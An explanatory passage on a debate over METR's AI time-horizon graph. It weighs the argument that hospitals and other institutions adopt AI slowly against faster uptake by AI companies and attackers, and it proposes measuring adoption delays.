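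They mainly argue that people and organizations change more slowly than AI does. Suppose a new model can plan cancer treatment as well as a specialist. A hospital still has to test it on its own patients, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff. If that takes three years and time horizons keep doubling every 129 days, they will double eight times before the hospital uses the model routinely, so the graph could be accurate throughout that period without patients benefiting.

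Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. METR and Epoch AI found such a gap when people judged the models' work, but there is still little evidence that it is growing.

The argument about slow organizations is most convincing for places like hospitals, schools and government offices. It is less convincing for AI companies, which can give a new model to their own researchers as soon as it works and have a strong incentive to do so. METR found that progress at Anthropic, one such company, had roughly doubled in speed. Criminals who use AI to break into computers don't have to wait for approval either. Harm could therefore spread faster than benefits. This may be why the three authors call society's ability to withstand and recover from such harm the most neglected defense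 against AI risks.

Both sides expect the line on METR's graph to keep rising, so more points on it would not settle this disagreement. It would help more to measure how long companies, public services and attackers take to start using each new ability, and whether that delay is getting shorter.
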